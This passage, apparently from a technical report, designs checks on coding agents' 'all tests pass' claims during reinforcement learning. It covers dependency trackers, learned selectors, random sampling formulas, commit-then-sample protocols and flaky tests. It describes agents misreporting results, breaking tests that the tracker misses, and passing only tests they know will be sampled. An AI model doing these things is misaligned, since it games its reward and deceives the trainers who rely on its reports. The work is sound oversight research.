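- Data files: `parser.py` might read the names of the months from `months.json`. A patch that misspells "March" in that file breaks `test_parser.py` without changing any source file.
- Reflection: a program can inspect its own classes and call a method by name, with no ordinary call in the code. Orso and colleagues also describe a program that counts the fields of a class, so that adding an unused field changes which branch runs. Their tool relies on the user to declare some of these cases.
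- Dynamic imports: a program that supports several calendars might join "calendars." and "gregorian" into a module name and import the result. Static analysis often cannot tell which file this loads. A recorded run shows the file, but it cannot show one that the patch adds. A program that imports everything in a folder will load the new file too.
- Services: a test that queries a database or web server depends on code and data elsewhere. A tracker might record the connection, but it has no record of what changed at the other end.

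Tracking dependencies through the operating system closes some of these gaps. Celik, Vasic and colleagues (2017) built RTSLinux, which uses a Linux kernel module to intercept the system calls that start processes or use files. It works with any programming language and covers every process that a test starts. Such a tracker would connect `test_parser.py` to `months.json`, but not to an environment variable or the contents of a remote database. Containers share the host machine's kernel, so a trainer would install the module on the host, outside the agent's container.

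A claim checker can also rerun the full suite whenever a patch touches something the tracker does not cover, such as a configuration file, a data file or a newly added module. The checker then skips fewer tests, but it skips a test only when the tracker's records indicate that the patch does not affect it. This fallback matters more if an agent learns to make changes that the tracker does not cover.

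### Why Python repositories are hard

The dependency trackers with the best measurements are for Java, while many training tasks for coding agents come from Python projects. SWE-bench takes all its tasks from 12 Python repositories. A compiled Java class contains the names of most classes it uses, so a static tool can read them from the file. Python looks up most names only when the line containing them runs.

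*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a static tool that links Python tests to code. The paper lists three things the tool cannot follow: dynamic dispatch, monkey-patching, and code generated at run time. In dynamic dispatch, the method that a call runs depends on the object's type at that moment. In monkey-patching, running code replaces a function in another module. Python tests often do this, for example to swap a slow network call for a fake one.

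Recording real runs avoids much of the guesswork but has its own problems. Python normally runs a module's top-level code only the first time a process imports it. If a hundred tests share a process, a simple line recorder links that code only to the first test that imports it, so only that test may be selected when the code changes. Recording whole files can instead select too many tests. Importing one module of a package often triggers imports of many others, so almost every test appears to depend on almost every file. Some projects, including scikit-learn, matplotlib and astropy in SWE-bench, also contain compiled code in other languages, which a Python line recorder does not cover.

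A trainer who draws tasks from hundreds of repositories needs to check that the dependency tracker works on each one, because an unusual test set-up can make the tracker's records useless.

### Predicting which tests will fail

Facebook's mobile code received several tens of thousands of changes a week, and selecting tests from the build graph produced on the order of 10,000 tests for each change. Almost 99.9% of the selected tests passed. Machalica and colleagues therefore trained a model to estimate how likely each test was to fail, so that the system could skip tests that were unlikely to fail.

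For each pair of a change and a test, the model receives six kinds of information:

- the extensions of the changed files, which indicate the programming language
- how many times developers changed those files in the last 3, 14 and 56 days
- how often the test failed in the last 7, 14, 28 and 56 days
- the project the test belongs to
- the number of individual tests in the test target
- the shortest distance in the build graph between a changed file and the test

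The team tried four other features, including the number of changed files and the number of people who had worked on those files, but dropped all four because they made the predictions worse overall.

None of the six describes what the change does to the code. If two patches edit the same files in the same version, every test gets the same score for both, even if one patch fixes a bug and the other deletes half the file. In reinforcement learning, eight attempts at one bug may well edit the same file, in which case this model would select the same tests for all eight.

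The model uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It gives each test a score between 0 and 1. For each change, the system runs every test that scores above a cutoff, along with a fixed number of the highest-scoring tests even if they fall below it.

#### Training labels

Training the model requires changes for which the results of all candidate tests are known. Facebook gets these by running every test the build graph selects for close to a quarter of its changes, using spare machines at quiet hours. If a test fails, the system tries it up to ten times and labels it a failure only if every attempt fails. Without these repeats, most failure labels would come from flaky tests, which outnumbered the consistent failures by about four to one. Machalica and colleagues also trained a model on unfiltered labels.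 When it selected 15% of the candidate tests, it appeared to catch about 90% of failures but caught only about 70% of the consistent ones.

The training data covers three months, and the most recent week is used for testing. Facebook trains a new model every week and replaces the old one only if the new one meets set targets.

#### Catching failures and catching faulty changes

Machalica and colleagues measure success in two ways. For a change d, let F_d be the set of tests that fail and S_d the set that the system selects. A change is faulty if at least one test fails.

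Test recall = Σ |S_d ∩ F_d| / Σ |F_d|

Change recall = (faulty changes with at least one failing test in S_d) / (all faulty changes)

Test recall is the share of individual failures that the system catches. Change recall is the share of faulty changes for which it catches at least one failure. Suppose two patches break ten tests each, and the system selects nine of the ten both times. Test recall is 90% and change recall is 100%. If instead one patch breaks 19 tests and another breaks one, and the system catches only the 19, test recall is 95% but change recall is 50%.

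Facebook set its model to exceed 95% on test recall and 99.9% on change recall. For the claim "all tests pass", change recall is the relevant measure, because one failure refutes the claim. For "only test X fails", a checker needs to find the other failures too, so test recall is closer to the relevant measure. The two measures are equal when every faulty change breaks exactly one test. If an agent's bad patches each break a single obscure test, a checker that misses that test misses the bad patch, whereas with Facebook's changes, catching one failure could make up for missing several others.

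Compared with running every test that the build graph selected, the system ran less than a third as many tests and halved the number of machines needed. The build graph selects up to a quarter of all tests on average, so the model runs roughly a twelfth of the suite at most. The two highest-scoring tests alone exposed a failure in 70% of faulty changes, but reaching 99.9% by rank alone took up to 230 tests per change. A checker could run the top two tests first and stop if either fails.

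### An average over past human changes

The 99.9% is an aggregate figure for changes that Facebook's programmers submitted in a particular period, and it need not hold for a coding agent's changes. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' patches with developers' fixes for the same 424 SWE-bench tasks. The developers changed an average of 39 lines in 1.3 files, while OpenHands, an open-source agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed an average of 474 lines in 5.2 files. A model trained on changes like the developers' would have seen few patches like OpenHands's.

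Even a selector that learned from an agent's patches would face a moving target, because training keeps changing what the agent does. Suppose faulty changes come in several kinds, where kind k makes up a share w_k of the total and the selector catches a share r_k of it. Then

change recall = Σ w_k r_k.

Suppose the selector catches only 10% of one kind of faulty change, which makes up one in a thousand faulty changes, and 99.99% of the rest. Change recall is then 99.9%, as at Facebook. If the hard kind grows to one in five during training, change recall falls to 82%, although neither the selector nor the tests have changed. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for instance because the agent has learned to avoid the common mistakes. It can also happen because patches that escape the check earn more reward.

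Facebook has two advantages that a training run lacks. Every few hours, it runs all tests on the latest shared version of the code, so failures that the model missed are found before release. By then, a training run would already have rewarded the agent and reinforced the behaviour. Facebook also has recent failure rates for every test, which were among the model's most useful features. A training repository is usually a frozen copy with no such history, so a trainer would have to build one from earlier attempts at the same task.

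Regular retraining would help, but checking whether the retrained model is good enough is slow. If a trainer copied Facebook and fully reran the tests for a quarter of DeepSWE's 512 rollouts, each step would yield 128 complete results. If half of those patches failed at least one test, each step would provide 64 faulty changes. To establish with 95% confidence that change recall is at least 99.9%, the trainer would need about 3,000 faulty changes with no misses. Collecting them would take 47 steps, nearly a quarter of the run, and the agent would have changed by then.

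A trainer can more easily defend a lower figure, such as 95%, because it requires only about 60 faulty changes without a miss. The practical way to use learned selection is to run the tests in the order the model ranks them and keep measuring its misses on full reruns.

### Language models and agents as test selectors

A language model can take the text of the patch and the bug report as input, which the Facebook model does not. Some agents already use a language model to choose regression tests. Ceka and colleagues traced five agents through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed subset of SWE-bench. They counted a test file as relevant if it contained pass-to-pass tests from the benchmark, then checked which files the agents ran.

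AutoCodeRover ran relevant tests in 100% of cases, because it runs the whole suite by default. Agentless runs the tests before writing a patch and has a language model filter them, and it ran relevant tests in 45% of cases. MASAI has no separate step for choosing regression tests and runs them together with its attempt to reproduce the bug, and it ran relevant tests in 4% of cases. SWE-Agent and OpenHands, which leave the order of work to the model, ran regression tests less often than the other three.

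The agents used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. The differences between designs are more informative, since the agent with perfect coverage made no selection. Choosing tests by hand is hard for people too, and Gligoric, Negara and colleagues describe it as tedious and error-prone in *An Empirical Evaluation and Comparison of Manual and Automated Test Selection*.

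An agent that selects tests unrelated to its patch can make false claims without being dishonest. Ceka and colleagues found that agents solved tasks more often when they had run relevant tests. This may be because relevant tests reveal bad patches, or because simpler tasks make both the tests and the fix easier to find.

#### Giving the agent a map from code to tests

Alonso and colleagues built TDAD to help agents choose better. It parses a Python repository and links tests to code through names, imports and function calls. For example, it assumes that `test_parser.py` tests `parser.py`. When files change, the tool gives each linked test a score:

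score = 0.7 × (weight of the type of link) + 0.3 × (confidence in the link).

A direct link has a weight of 0.95 and a confidence of 1, so it scores 0.965. A test that only imports a changed file has a weight of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.45, so it scores 0.485. The tool selects at most 50 tests by default. The agent receives the links in a text file, with 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, search that file for related tests and run them.

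Alonso and colleagues tested this on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model. The pass-to-pass tests show how often the patches broke behavior that had worked before.

| | No help | Told to write tests first | Same instruction plus the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-empty patches | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
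| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Tasks solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |

The number of broken tests fell by 72%, but the share of patches that broke at least one test did not fall. Two tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer failures. On one astropy task, the patch without help broke all 322 tests and the patch with the map broke 12. On the other task, the patch without help broke all 80 tests, while the agent with the map submitted an empty patch, which the evaluation left out. Excluding these two tasks, 1.81% of tests broke with no help and 1.74% broke with the map.

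The poor result for the instruction to write tests first also comes mostly from a few tasks. Four patches that broke every pass-to-pass test account for 683 of the 799 failures. Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests and acknowledge that smaller effects could be noise with so few tasks.

For a claim check, the share of patches that break at least one test matters more than the total number of broken tests. The map did not lower that share, so "all tests pass" was not true more often.

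In a second experiment, on 25 tasks with a different small model and agent, the number of solved tasks rose from six to eight. No patch broke a pass-to-pass test with or without the map, so this experiment provides no evidence on whether the map reduces regressions. Before this experiment, Alonso and colleagues had let a coding agent revise the tool over 15 rounds, keeping changes that did not reduce the number of solved tasks. The largest gain came from shortening the instructions from 107 lines to 20, not from better links between code and tests.

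TDAD could also serve as the selector in a claim check, but its accuracy in that role is unknown. Alonso and colleagues counted the tests that patches broke but did not count how many of those tests the map had listed. A trainer could measure its accuracy by running the full suite on a sample of patches and comparing the failures with the map. The cap of 50 tests would need particular attention because a change to a central module can affect hundreds.

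## Random sampling: how many tests catch a false claim

Dependency trackers and learned models can miss the same test every time, as with the misspelled month in `months.json`. A random draw avoids this because every test has a known chance of running, called its inclusion probability, whatever the patch changed. The detection probability is the chance that a check exposes a claim as false, given that it is false. For a simple random draw, it depends only on the number of tests available, the number drawn, and the number that would expose the false claim if run.

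### The detection formula

Suppose an agent reports "all tests pass" on a suite of N tests, but d of them fail. The checker draws k different tests at random and runs them. The false claim survives only if all k come from the N − d tests that pass. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, there are C(N, k) equally likely draws, and C(N − d, k) of them contain no failing test. Therefore

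detection probability = 1 − C(N − d, k) / C(N, k).

With ten tests, two failures and a draw of three, 56 of the 120 possible draws miss both failures, so the check catches the claim 53% of the time. When only one test fails, the formula reduces to k/N. For a suite of 2,000 tests, it gives these results:

| Failing tests | Detection with 100 tests | Tests needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,900 |
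| 5 | 23% | 901 |
| 20 | 64% | 277 |
| 200 | Over 99.99% | 29 |
| 1,000 | Practically certain | 5 |

Random sampling can therefore expose wholesale fabrication with few test runs. If an agent breaks half the suite and reports that everything passes, running five randomly chosen tests will almost always reveal a failure. Catching a single regression 95% of the time takes 1,900 of the 2,000 tests, so the checker may as well run them all. The formula holds only if a failing test fails every time it runs, which is not true of flaky tests.

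In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use the same formula for a client that checks random blocks of a file on a server it doesn't trust. If the server has damaged 1% of 10,000 blocks, checking 460 reveals the damage with a probability above 99%. The number needed depends on the damaged share and hardly at all on the size of the file, so 460 would also be enough for a file of a million blocks with 1% damaged. But if the server has damaged only one of the 10,000 blocks, checking 460 finds it 4.6% of the time.

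Ateniese and colleagues address this weakness with an error-correcting code. The client adds redundant blocks from which it can rebuild a few damaged ones, so the server can do lasting harm only by damaging many blocks, which random checks would detect. This remedy does not work for test suites. If only one test covers the year 2000, for example, a checker cannot work out its result from those of the other tests.

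Smaller suites need a larger share of their tests run for the same chance of catching a false claim. The training repositories in *ProgramGym* (2026), where agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, have 404 test cases each on average. If 1% of those fail, there are four failing tests, and a checker must run 213 tests, more than half the suite, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a suite of 2,000 tests with 1% failing, the checker needs to run only 14% of them for the same chance.

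The formula also assumes that the checker draws tests one by one. Test runners often run whole files, because the tests in a file share their set-up. Suppose 2,000 tests sit in 100 files of 20, and a patch breaks all 20 tests in one file. Drawing five files still runs 100 tests, but the detection probability is 5%, compared with 64% for 100 tests drawn individually. Failures caused by one bug often fall in the same file, so a checker that draws files should use numbers of files for N, d and k.

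### What a clean sample shows

If all k sampled tests pass, the checker can put an upper limit on p, the share of tests that fail. The chance that k draws all pass is about (1 − p)^k. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/k, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has operated 100 times without a certain complication can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%.

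For the suite of 2,000, a clean sample of 100 puts the upper bound on failing tests at about 60, or 57 by the exact formula. A clean sample is therefore useful evidence that the patch has not broken a large part of the program, but weak evidence that the agent's claim of no failures is literally true.

The 95% also does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. That chance depends on how often such claims are false as well. Suppose one claim in ten is false, and each false claim has a single failing test. Of 1,000 claims, 900 are true and 100 are false, and sampling 100 tests per claim catches five of the false ones. Among the 995 claims with clean samples, 95 are still false, so the share of false claims has fallen only from 10% to 9.5%. If each false claim had 20 failing tests instead, the share would fall to 3.8%.

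Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn against using the upper limit as an estimate in later decisions, because a limit that looks cautious may make those decisions worse. They recommend using whatever else is known about the likely rate. A trainer with results from past full reruns has such information, though it becomes outdated as the agent changes.

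### Random samples against safe and minimised ones

*An Empirical Study of Regression Test Selection Techniques* (Graves, Harrold and colleagues, 2001) compared random samples with other ways of choosing tests. The study used the seven small Siemens programs, the game server *player*, and *space*, a 6,218-line interpreter with 33 versions that each contain one real fault. For each program, the researchers took 200 test suites. Half met a coverage rule, such as running every edge of the control-flow graph, and the other half were random suites of matching sizes. They applied each technique to each suite on every faulty version and recorded whether the chosen subset contained a test that revealed a fault.

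| Technique | Tests selected | Median fault detection |
|---|---|---|
| Safe selection with DejaVu | Median 60%, but about 5% on *player* and 99% on *schedule2* | 100% |
| Random 25% | 25% | 88% |
| Minimisation | One test in 84% of cases, never more than 12 | 16% |

Minimisation here means choosing the fewest tests that cover the changed code. Its poor result fits the earlier finding that most tests that reach a fault don't reveal it. Random selection needs no analysis of the code, and it matched minimisation with fewer than five extra tests on average.

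The detection formula explains why the 88% is so much higher than the 5% in the table for a suite of 2,000. A 25% sample catches a fault 87% of the time when seven tests reveal it and 25% of the time when only one does. The test suites in this experiment had plenty of overlap. At least three tests could detect each Siemens bug, and for the small programs and *space* the full collections of tests ran each reachable edge at least 30 times. The scoring was also lenient, since every technique scored a success when no test in the full suite revealed the fault.

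Graves and colleagues then compared safe selection with random samples of the same average size. In half of the program versions, the random samples found the fault at least 96.7% as often as safe selection with the coverage-based suites, and at least 89% as often with the random suites. The results differ sharply by program, so these overall figures don't show that safe selection is hardly worth its analysis. Equal-sized random samples reached 96.7% in 22 of 23 versions of *tot_info*, but in none of the five versions of *player*.

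Random sampling is a good substitute for safe selection mainly where safe selection skips few tests. For many of the small programs, safe selection picks most of the suite, and a random sample that large also finds nearly every fault. On *player*, safe selection picks about eight of 154 tests and still finds every fault. Typically one to seven of the 154 tests reveal a given fault, so eight random tests would find it 5% to 32% of the time.

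### A few tests in every rollout, or every test in a few

A trainer who can afford 5% of the cost of full reruns can spend it in two ways. One is to run a random 5% of the tests for every rollout. The other is to choose 5% of the rollouts at random and run the full suite on those. For a general fraction q, the probability of catching a particular false claim is

- about 1 − (1 − q)^d if every rollout gets a sample of tests
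- q if a sample of rollouts gets every test.

The two methods are equally likely to catch a false claim when d = 1. For any larger d, (1 − q)^d is smaller than 1 − q, so sampling tests catches more. Suppose a training step contains ten false claims, each hiding 20 failures. On average, running 5% of the tests in every rollout catches about six of these claims, whereas fully rerunning 5% of the rollouts catches one every two steps. A full rerun finds all 20 failures behind a false claim, but one is enough to show that the claim is false, and the remaining computing time could have gone to other rollouts.

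If the aim is to refute as many false claims as possible and test time is the only constraint, sampling tests is never worse than running full suites. A trainer still needs some full reruns to confirm claims and to measure what a learned selector misses.

#### The fixed cost of a container

Test time is not the only cost. Before any test can run, the system must create a container, load the repository and its libraries, and apply the patch. The cost is nearly the same for one test as for 2,000. If it takes s seconds, and the full suite takes T seconds, then sampling tests costs s + qT per rollout. Spending the same amount on full reruns covers a fraction

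r = (s + qT) / (s + T)

of the rollouts, which is larger than q. Sampling tests now catches more only if (1 − q)^(d − 1) < T / (s + T).

Measured start-up times are large enough to matter. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, trained agents with ordinary containers and found that preparing one took about 90 seconds, while computing the reward took about 15. With s = 90 and a 5% sample of tests, the comparison depends heavily on how long the suite takes:

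| Time for the full suite | Rollouts that the same budget could fully rerun | Failures needed before sampling tests catches more |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 86% | 39 |
| 5 minutes | 27% | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 9.5% | 2 |

Sampling is a bad idea for the 15-second suite because it takes 91 seconds per rollout, while running every test would take only 105. For the 30-minute suite, the fixed cost hardly matters unless the patch breaks a single test.

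Starting containers for all of the DeepSWE run's roughly 102,400 rollouts, at 90 seconds each, would take 2,560 container-hours. Running 5% of the tests would take at most 427 hours under the training limit of 5 minutes per run, so starting containers would take at least six times as long as running tests.

Yuan and colleagues cut the 90 seconds of preparation to about 24 by replacing the containers with isolated folders and unpacking a stored Python environment into each. With a 5-minute suite, sampling tests then catches more when at least three tests fail, instead of at least seven. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compares containers, virtual machines and hosted sandboxes. The time before the first command varied by a factor of up to 110, but when the work included copying a repository, patching it and running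 tests, the slowest system took about 1.9 times as long as the fastest. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes, and a hosted sandbox started fastest in their tests.

Start-up can also take far longer than usual. *RollArt* (2025), which describes a large training system, reports that resetting an environment could take hundreds of seconds in production, partly because many machines were downloading container images over the same network. A trainer who starts a second wave of containers for checking may cause the same congestion.

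The trainer can often avoid most of the fixed overhead by adding the sampled tests to the reward run, which needs a fresh container with the patch applied anyway. Then the only extra time is the time the tests take to run, and sampling tests is again at least as good as sampling rollouts. Reusing the agent's container would also save time, but the agent may have changed the libraries or the test runner in it.

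When test suites are short, the trainer may not need to sample. *Dockerless* (2026) reports an experiment with three sources of reward, one of which was running the tests. Rollouts took 2,308 seconds on average, and computing the reward took between 41 and 180 seconds. A check that adds so little time to a rollout can usually cover every test.

### Drawing some tests more often than others

A checker that knows which tests a patch probably affects can sample those at a higher rate and still sample some of the rest. Suppose a dependency tracker marks 200 of 2,000 tests as affected. The checker runs a random half of these and a random 5% of the other 1,800, for a total of 100 + 90 = 190 tests. A plain random draw of 190 tests would catch any single failure 9.5% of the time. The weighted draw catches a single failure among the marked tests 50% of the time, and one the tracker overlooked 5% of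 the time.

If the checker can run every affected test, it should, because the safety argument covers only complete safe subsets. Whether or not it does, every other test needs a nonzero probability of being selected. Otherwise, a failure that the tracker misses would never be found, and an agent could learn to break those tests without being caught. The trainer would also have no data showing that the tracker was missing anything.

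Uneven draws distort simple counts, because failures among the affected tests turn up more often than their numbers warrant. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the standard correction. Each failure found counts as 1/π, where π is that test's inclusion probability:

estimated total failures = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the failing tests in the sample.

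A failure among the affected tests counts as 1/0.5 = 2, and a failure among the rest counts as 1/0.05 = 20. The estimate is right on average because a failing test is sampled with probability π and then counts as 1/π, so its average contribution is exactly 1. π must not be zero, because a failing test that can never be sampled contributes nothing, whatever its weight.

Suppose a patch breaks 12 tests, ten of them among the affected tests and two among the rest. A typical sample contains five of the ten and neither of the two, so the estimate is 5 × 2 = 10. About one sample in ten also contains one of the two, and the estimate is then about 30. The average estimate over many samples is 12. Without the correction, scaling up the failures found in 190 tests to a suite of 2,000 would give about 54 on average.

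One rollout's estimate is thus too erratic to be very useful, and refuting "all tests pass" doesn't require an estimate. The method is more useful over many rollouts. If the checker finds three failures among the supposedly unaffected tests it samples in a training step, the best estimate is that the tracker missed 60 failures. If that estimate rose over several steps, it would suggest that the agent's patches are increasingly causing failures the tracker doesn't detect.

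#### How to divide the sample

Stratified sampling splits the tests into groups, called strata, and draws from each. The grouping need not be accurate for the estimate to be right on average. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* with language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and checked a random sample from each group. The stated confidence was often badly wrong, yet the estimates of overall accuracy showed almost no bias, because confidence only determined which group an answer belonged to. Similarly, a tracker that mislabels some tests would add almost no bias to an estimate of total failures.

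How the checks are divided among groups affects precision. With 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers, Choi and colleagues got a typical error of 4.56 percentage points when they gave every group the same number, and 2.46 when they divided the checks in proportion to group size. Equal division was less precise because it wasted checks on tiny groups. Neyman allocation gives each group a share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. It reduced the error only slightly further, to 2.41, and it requires knowing the standard deviations in advance.

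Estimating the number of failures and catching false claims require different divisions of the sample. In the example with 12 failures, about four fifths of the estimate's variance comes from the 1,800 supposedly unaffected tests, because each failure found there counts as 20. Neyman allocation would move some checks to that group, giving about 80 tests to the affected group and 110 to the rest. If the only goal is to refute this agent's claim, more checks should go to the affected tests, since they fail far more often. A reasonable compromise is to give most of the sample to the affected tests and set the minimum for the others by how quickly the trainer wants to notice that the tracker is failing.

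### Commitment before the draw

Sampling works only if the agent's claim is fixed before anyone draws the sample. If the agent learns the sample first, it can run just those 100 tests, fix what fails and report truthfully on them, leaving the other 1,900 unchecked. If it can still edit the code afterwards, the checker may test a different version from the one the agent reported on. If the agent reports only that "the tests look good", a failing test in the sample may not contradict the claim.

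The agent should therefore submit a list with one result for each test and an identifier for the exact version of the code the results describe. A Git commit hash works, because it is computed from the files and changes if any of them changes. The list should allow "not run" as an entry so that an honest agent isn't forced to guess. The trainer saves the list, ends the agent's access to the files, and only then draws the random sample of tests.

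Computer scientists worked out this order of events for computing on strangers' machines. Du, Jia and colleagues (2004), in *Uncheatable grid computing*, asked how a supervisor can tell whether a participant has computed a function for every input it was given, or only for some. Their solution, which Murugesan and Du, in *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, later applied to matching molecules, has two steps:

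1. The participant hashes its results in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. It sends this to the supervisor. Changing any result would change the final hash.
2. The supervisor picks results at random. The participant sends each one with the few neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the final hash, and the supervisor recomputes the result itself.

In one application, the supervisor checked 1,000 of 10 billion scores, and the participant sent 0.53 megabytes instead of the 20 gigabytes needed to send every score. A trainer can skip the tree of hashes, because a list of 2,000 passes and failures is small enough to store in full. The order still matters, and so does keeping the amount of checking secret. *TOPO* (2024), a similar scheme for scientific analyses, relies on the publisher of the results not knowing how much of the analysis a verifier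 will recompute.

When an agent reports a list of results, d in the detection formula is the number of false entries. Sampling can therefore also check claims such as "only test X fails". If the agent reports two failures, but those two tests and three others fail, d is 3, and each of the three is as likely to be drawn as any other test.

The comparison with grid computing is imperfect because test results are easy to guess. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) gives the chance of catching a contractor who cheats on a share c of the inputs as 1 − (1 − c)^i after i random checks. At c = 10%, 44 checks give a 99% chance of detection. The formula treats every skipped computation as a wrong answer, which is reasonable when the answers are hard to guess. But most tests pass, so an agent that runs nothing and writes "pass" for all 2,000 tests is wrong only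 about the ones that fail. If one test fails, 100 random checks catch this agent 5% of the time, the same rate as for an agent that ran the whole suite and overlooked one failure. The trainer needs the command log to tell the two apart.

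## Flaky tests: when a true claim fails the rerun

Flaky tests can give different results on the same code, so a rerun can contradict a truthful report. Suppose an agent writes "all tests pass", and one of the 100 tests that the checker reruns fails. There are three possible explanations:

- The claim was false. The test fails on the submitted code, and the agent either never ran it or misreported the result.
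- The test is flaky. It passed for the agent and failed for the checker, on the same code and in the same environment.
- The environments differ. The checker may have another version of a library, no network access, a busier machine or a shorter time limit.

Repeating the test in the same environment helps identify flakiness, because a mix of passes and failures means something behaves unpredictably. Running it in a copy of the agent's container shows whether the environment is the cause. Reading the test's code is a poor substitute for these runs. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests* (2026) argues that flakiness arises from how a test interacts with the program and its surroundings at run time, so the code alone is not enough to identify many kinds of flakiness.

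### How common flaky tests are

At Facebook, flaky failures outnumbered consistent ones about four to one. Machalica and colleagues expect the flaky share of failures to rise when more tests run, because a flaky test can fail on any change, even one that doesn't affect it. A checker that samples the whole suite will therefore get a higher proportion of flaky failures than one that reruns only affected tests.

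Flaky tests have many causes. Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026), in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, used language models to classify the causes in 559 reports of flaky tests that SAP's developers had fixed. Concurrency, where the result depends on the timing of parallel operations, accounted for 23%, and time limits for 16%.

The repositories used to train agents seem to have fewer flaky tests, partly because their curators remove unstable tasks. For *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) ran the full test suite of each of 33,049 candidate tasks three times and dropped the 970 (2.9%) whose results varied. In *Scaling Agentic RL* (2026), Prime Intellect reports dropping 56 of the 4,578 tasks in R2E-Gym, another training set, because the reference fix failed its tests. Most of the 56 had tests sensitive to timing or the network.

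Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, found even less instability on SWE-bench Verified. They graded 1,929 patches from the archive of a self-improving coding agent three times each under normal conditions. Only two patches, both for the same task, got inconsistent verdicts.

A few screening runs mostly catch tests that fail often. If a test fails spuriously once in 100 runs, three runs have a 3% chance of exposing it and 50 runs have a 39% chance. If it fails once in 1,000 runs, the chances are 0.3% and 5%. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) uses three runs, while *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 50. Finding nearly all the tests that rarely fail takes far more runs. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) ran the test suites of 23 releases of a quantum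 computing library 10,000 times each and found 62 flaky tests among 27,026.

### How often a rerun accuses an honest agent

Suppose every test in a suite has a small chance f of failing spuriously, independently of the others. If the agent's claim is true and the checker runs k tests, then

chance of a false accusation = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 0.1%, a sample of 100 tests contradicts a true claim about 10% of the time, and a full run of 2,000 tests does so about 86% of the time. Running more tests catches more false claims but also raises the chance of accusing an honest agent.

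Suppose again that one claim in ten is false, and that each false claim leaves out 20 failures among 2,000 tests. If we check 1,000 claims by rerunning a sample of 100 tests for each, we will catch about 64 of the 100 false claims. The reruns will also contradict about 86 of the 900 true ones, so most of the claims that fail the check will come from honest agents.

Assuming that tests fail independently overstates the problem for full reruns. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) examined 810 flaky tests in 24 Java projects and found that 75% belonged to clusters that tend to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. If all 2,000 tests fell into clusters of that size, and each cluster always failed as a unit, the 86% would drop to about 14%. The figure for the sample would drop only from 10% to 7%, because 100 random tests would still include tests from about half of the clusters.

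A uniform rate of 0.1% is also pessimistic for a training set. If all of Badertdinov and colleagues' candidate tasks were equally unstable, their 2.9% would mean that about 1% of full runs give a spurious result. Even at that rate, if all 512 rollouts in a DeepSWE step truthfully reported that every test passed, full reruns would contradict about five of them. At the rates in Anthropic's system card, a step that size would contain one to three flagged misreports. Screening out unstable tasks would reduce the number of false accusations, but a checker looking for rare misreports needs their rate to be very low.

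### Tests that depend on what ran before them

An order-dependent test passes or fails depending on which tests ran before it. Suppose `test_load_months` reads the month names into a table that all tests share, and `test_parse_march` uses that table. If a checker samples only `test_parse_march`, the table is empty and the test fails, although it passes in every full run. An earlier test can also cause a failure. If `test_french` switches the program to French and never switches it back, `test_parse_march` passes only if it runs before `test_french`.

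In *Dependent-Test-Aware Regression Testing Techniques*, Lam, Shi and colleagues (2020) took 11 modules from eight Java projects, all known to contain order-dependent tests, and applied 12 algorithms that select tests, reorder them or split them between machines. Only 3% of the human-written tests were order-dependent, yet at least one algorithm caused a spurious failure in nine of the 11 human-written suites. The same happened in all five automatically generated suites that contained order-dependent tests.

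Reordering tests caused more failures than leaving tests out. The two selection algorithms that kept the original order made 1% of the human-written order-dependent tests fail, while the four that reordered the selected tests made between 5% and 31% fail. Splitting a suite between machines, which a checker might do to speed up a full rerun, made 2% or 5% fail, depending on how the algorithm divided the tests. A checker should therefore run its sample in the suite's usual order, even though running the tests most likely to fail first would refute false claims sooner.

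Simple retries do not help here, because the test fails every time it runs in the same wrong order. Lam and colleagues instead gave the algorithms a list of known dependencies, which the algorithms used to add missing tests and correct the order. This removed 80% of the spurious failures and made the runs only 1% slower on average. Compiling the list can take up to about half an hour per dependent test for a suite that runs in three minutes. The list can also go out of date. For one project, selection with the list caused 25% more failures than selection without it, because the list came from an earlier version and missed a dependency.

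The agent's patch can also create new dependencies between tests, as Li and Shi (2022) point out, and running only the affected tests is not enough to find them. Suppose a patch removes the code that resets the language between tests. In a full run, `test_parse_march` fails after `test_french`, so "all tests pass" is false. Either test passes without the other, and a 5% random sample contains both only about once in 400 draws, so a partial rerun can hide a real failure as well as cause a spurious one.

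### When the checker's environment differs

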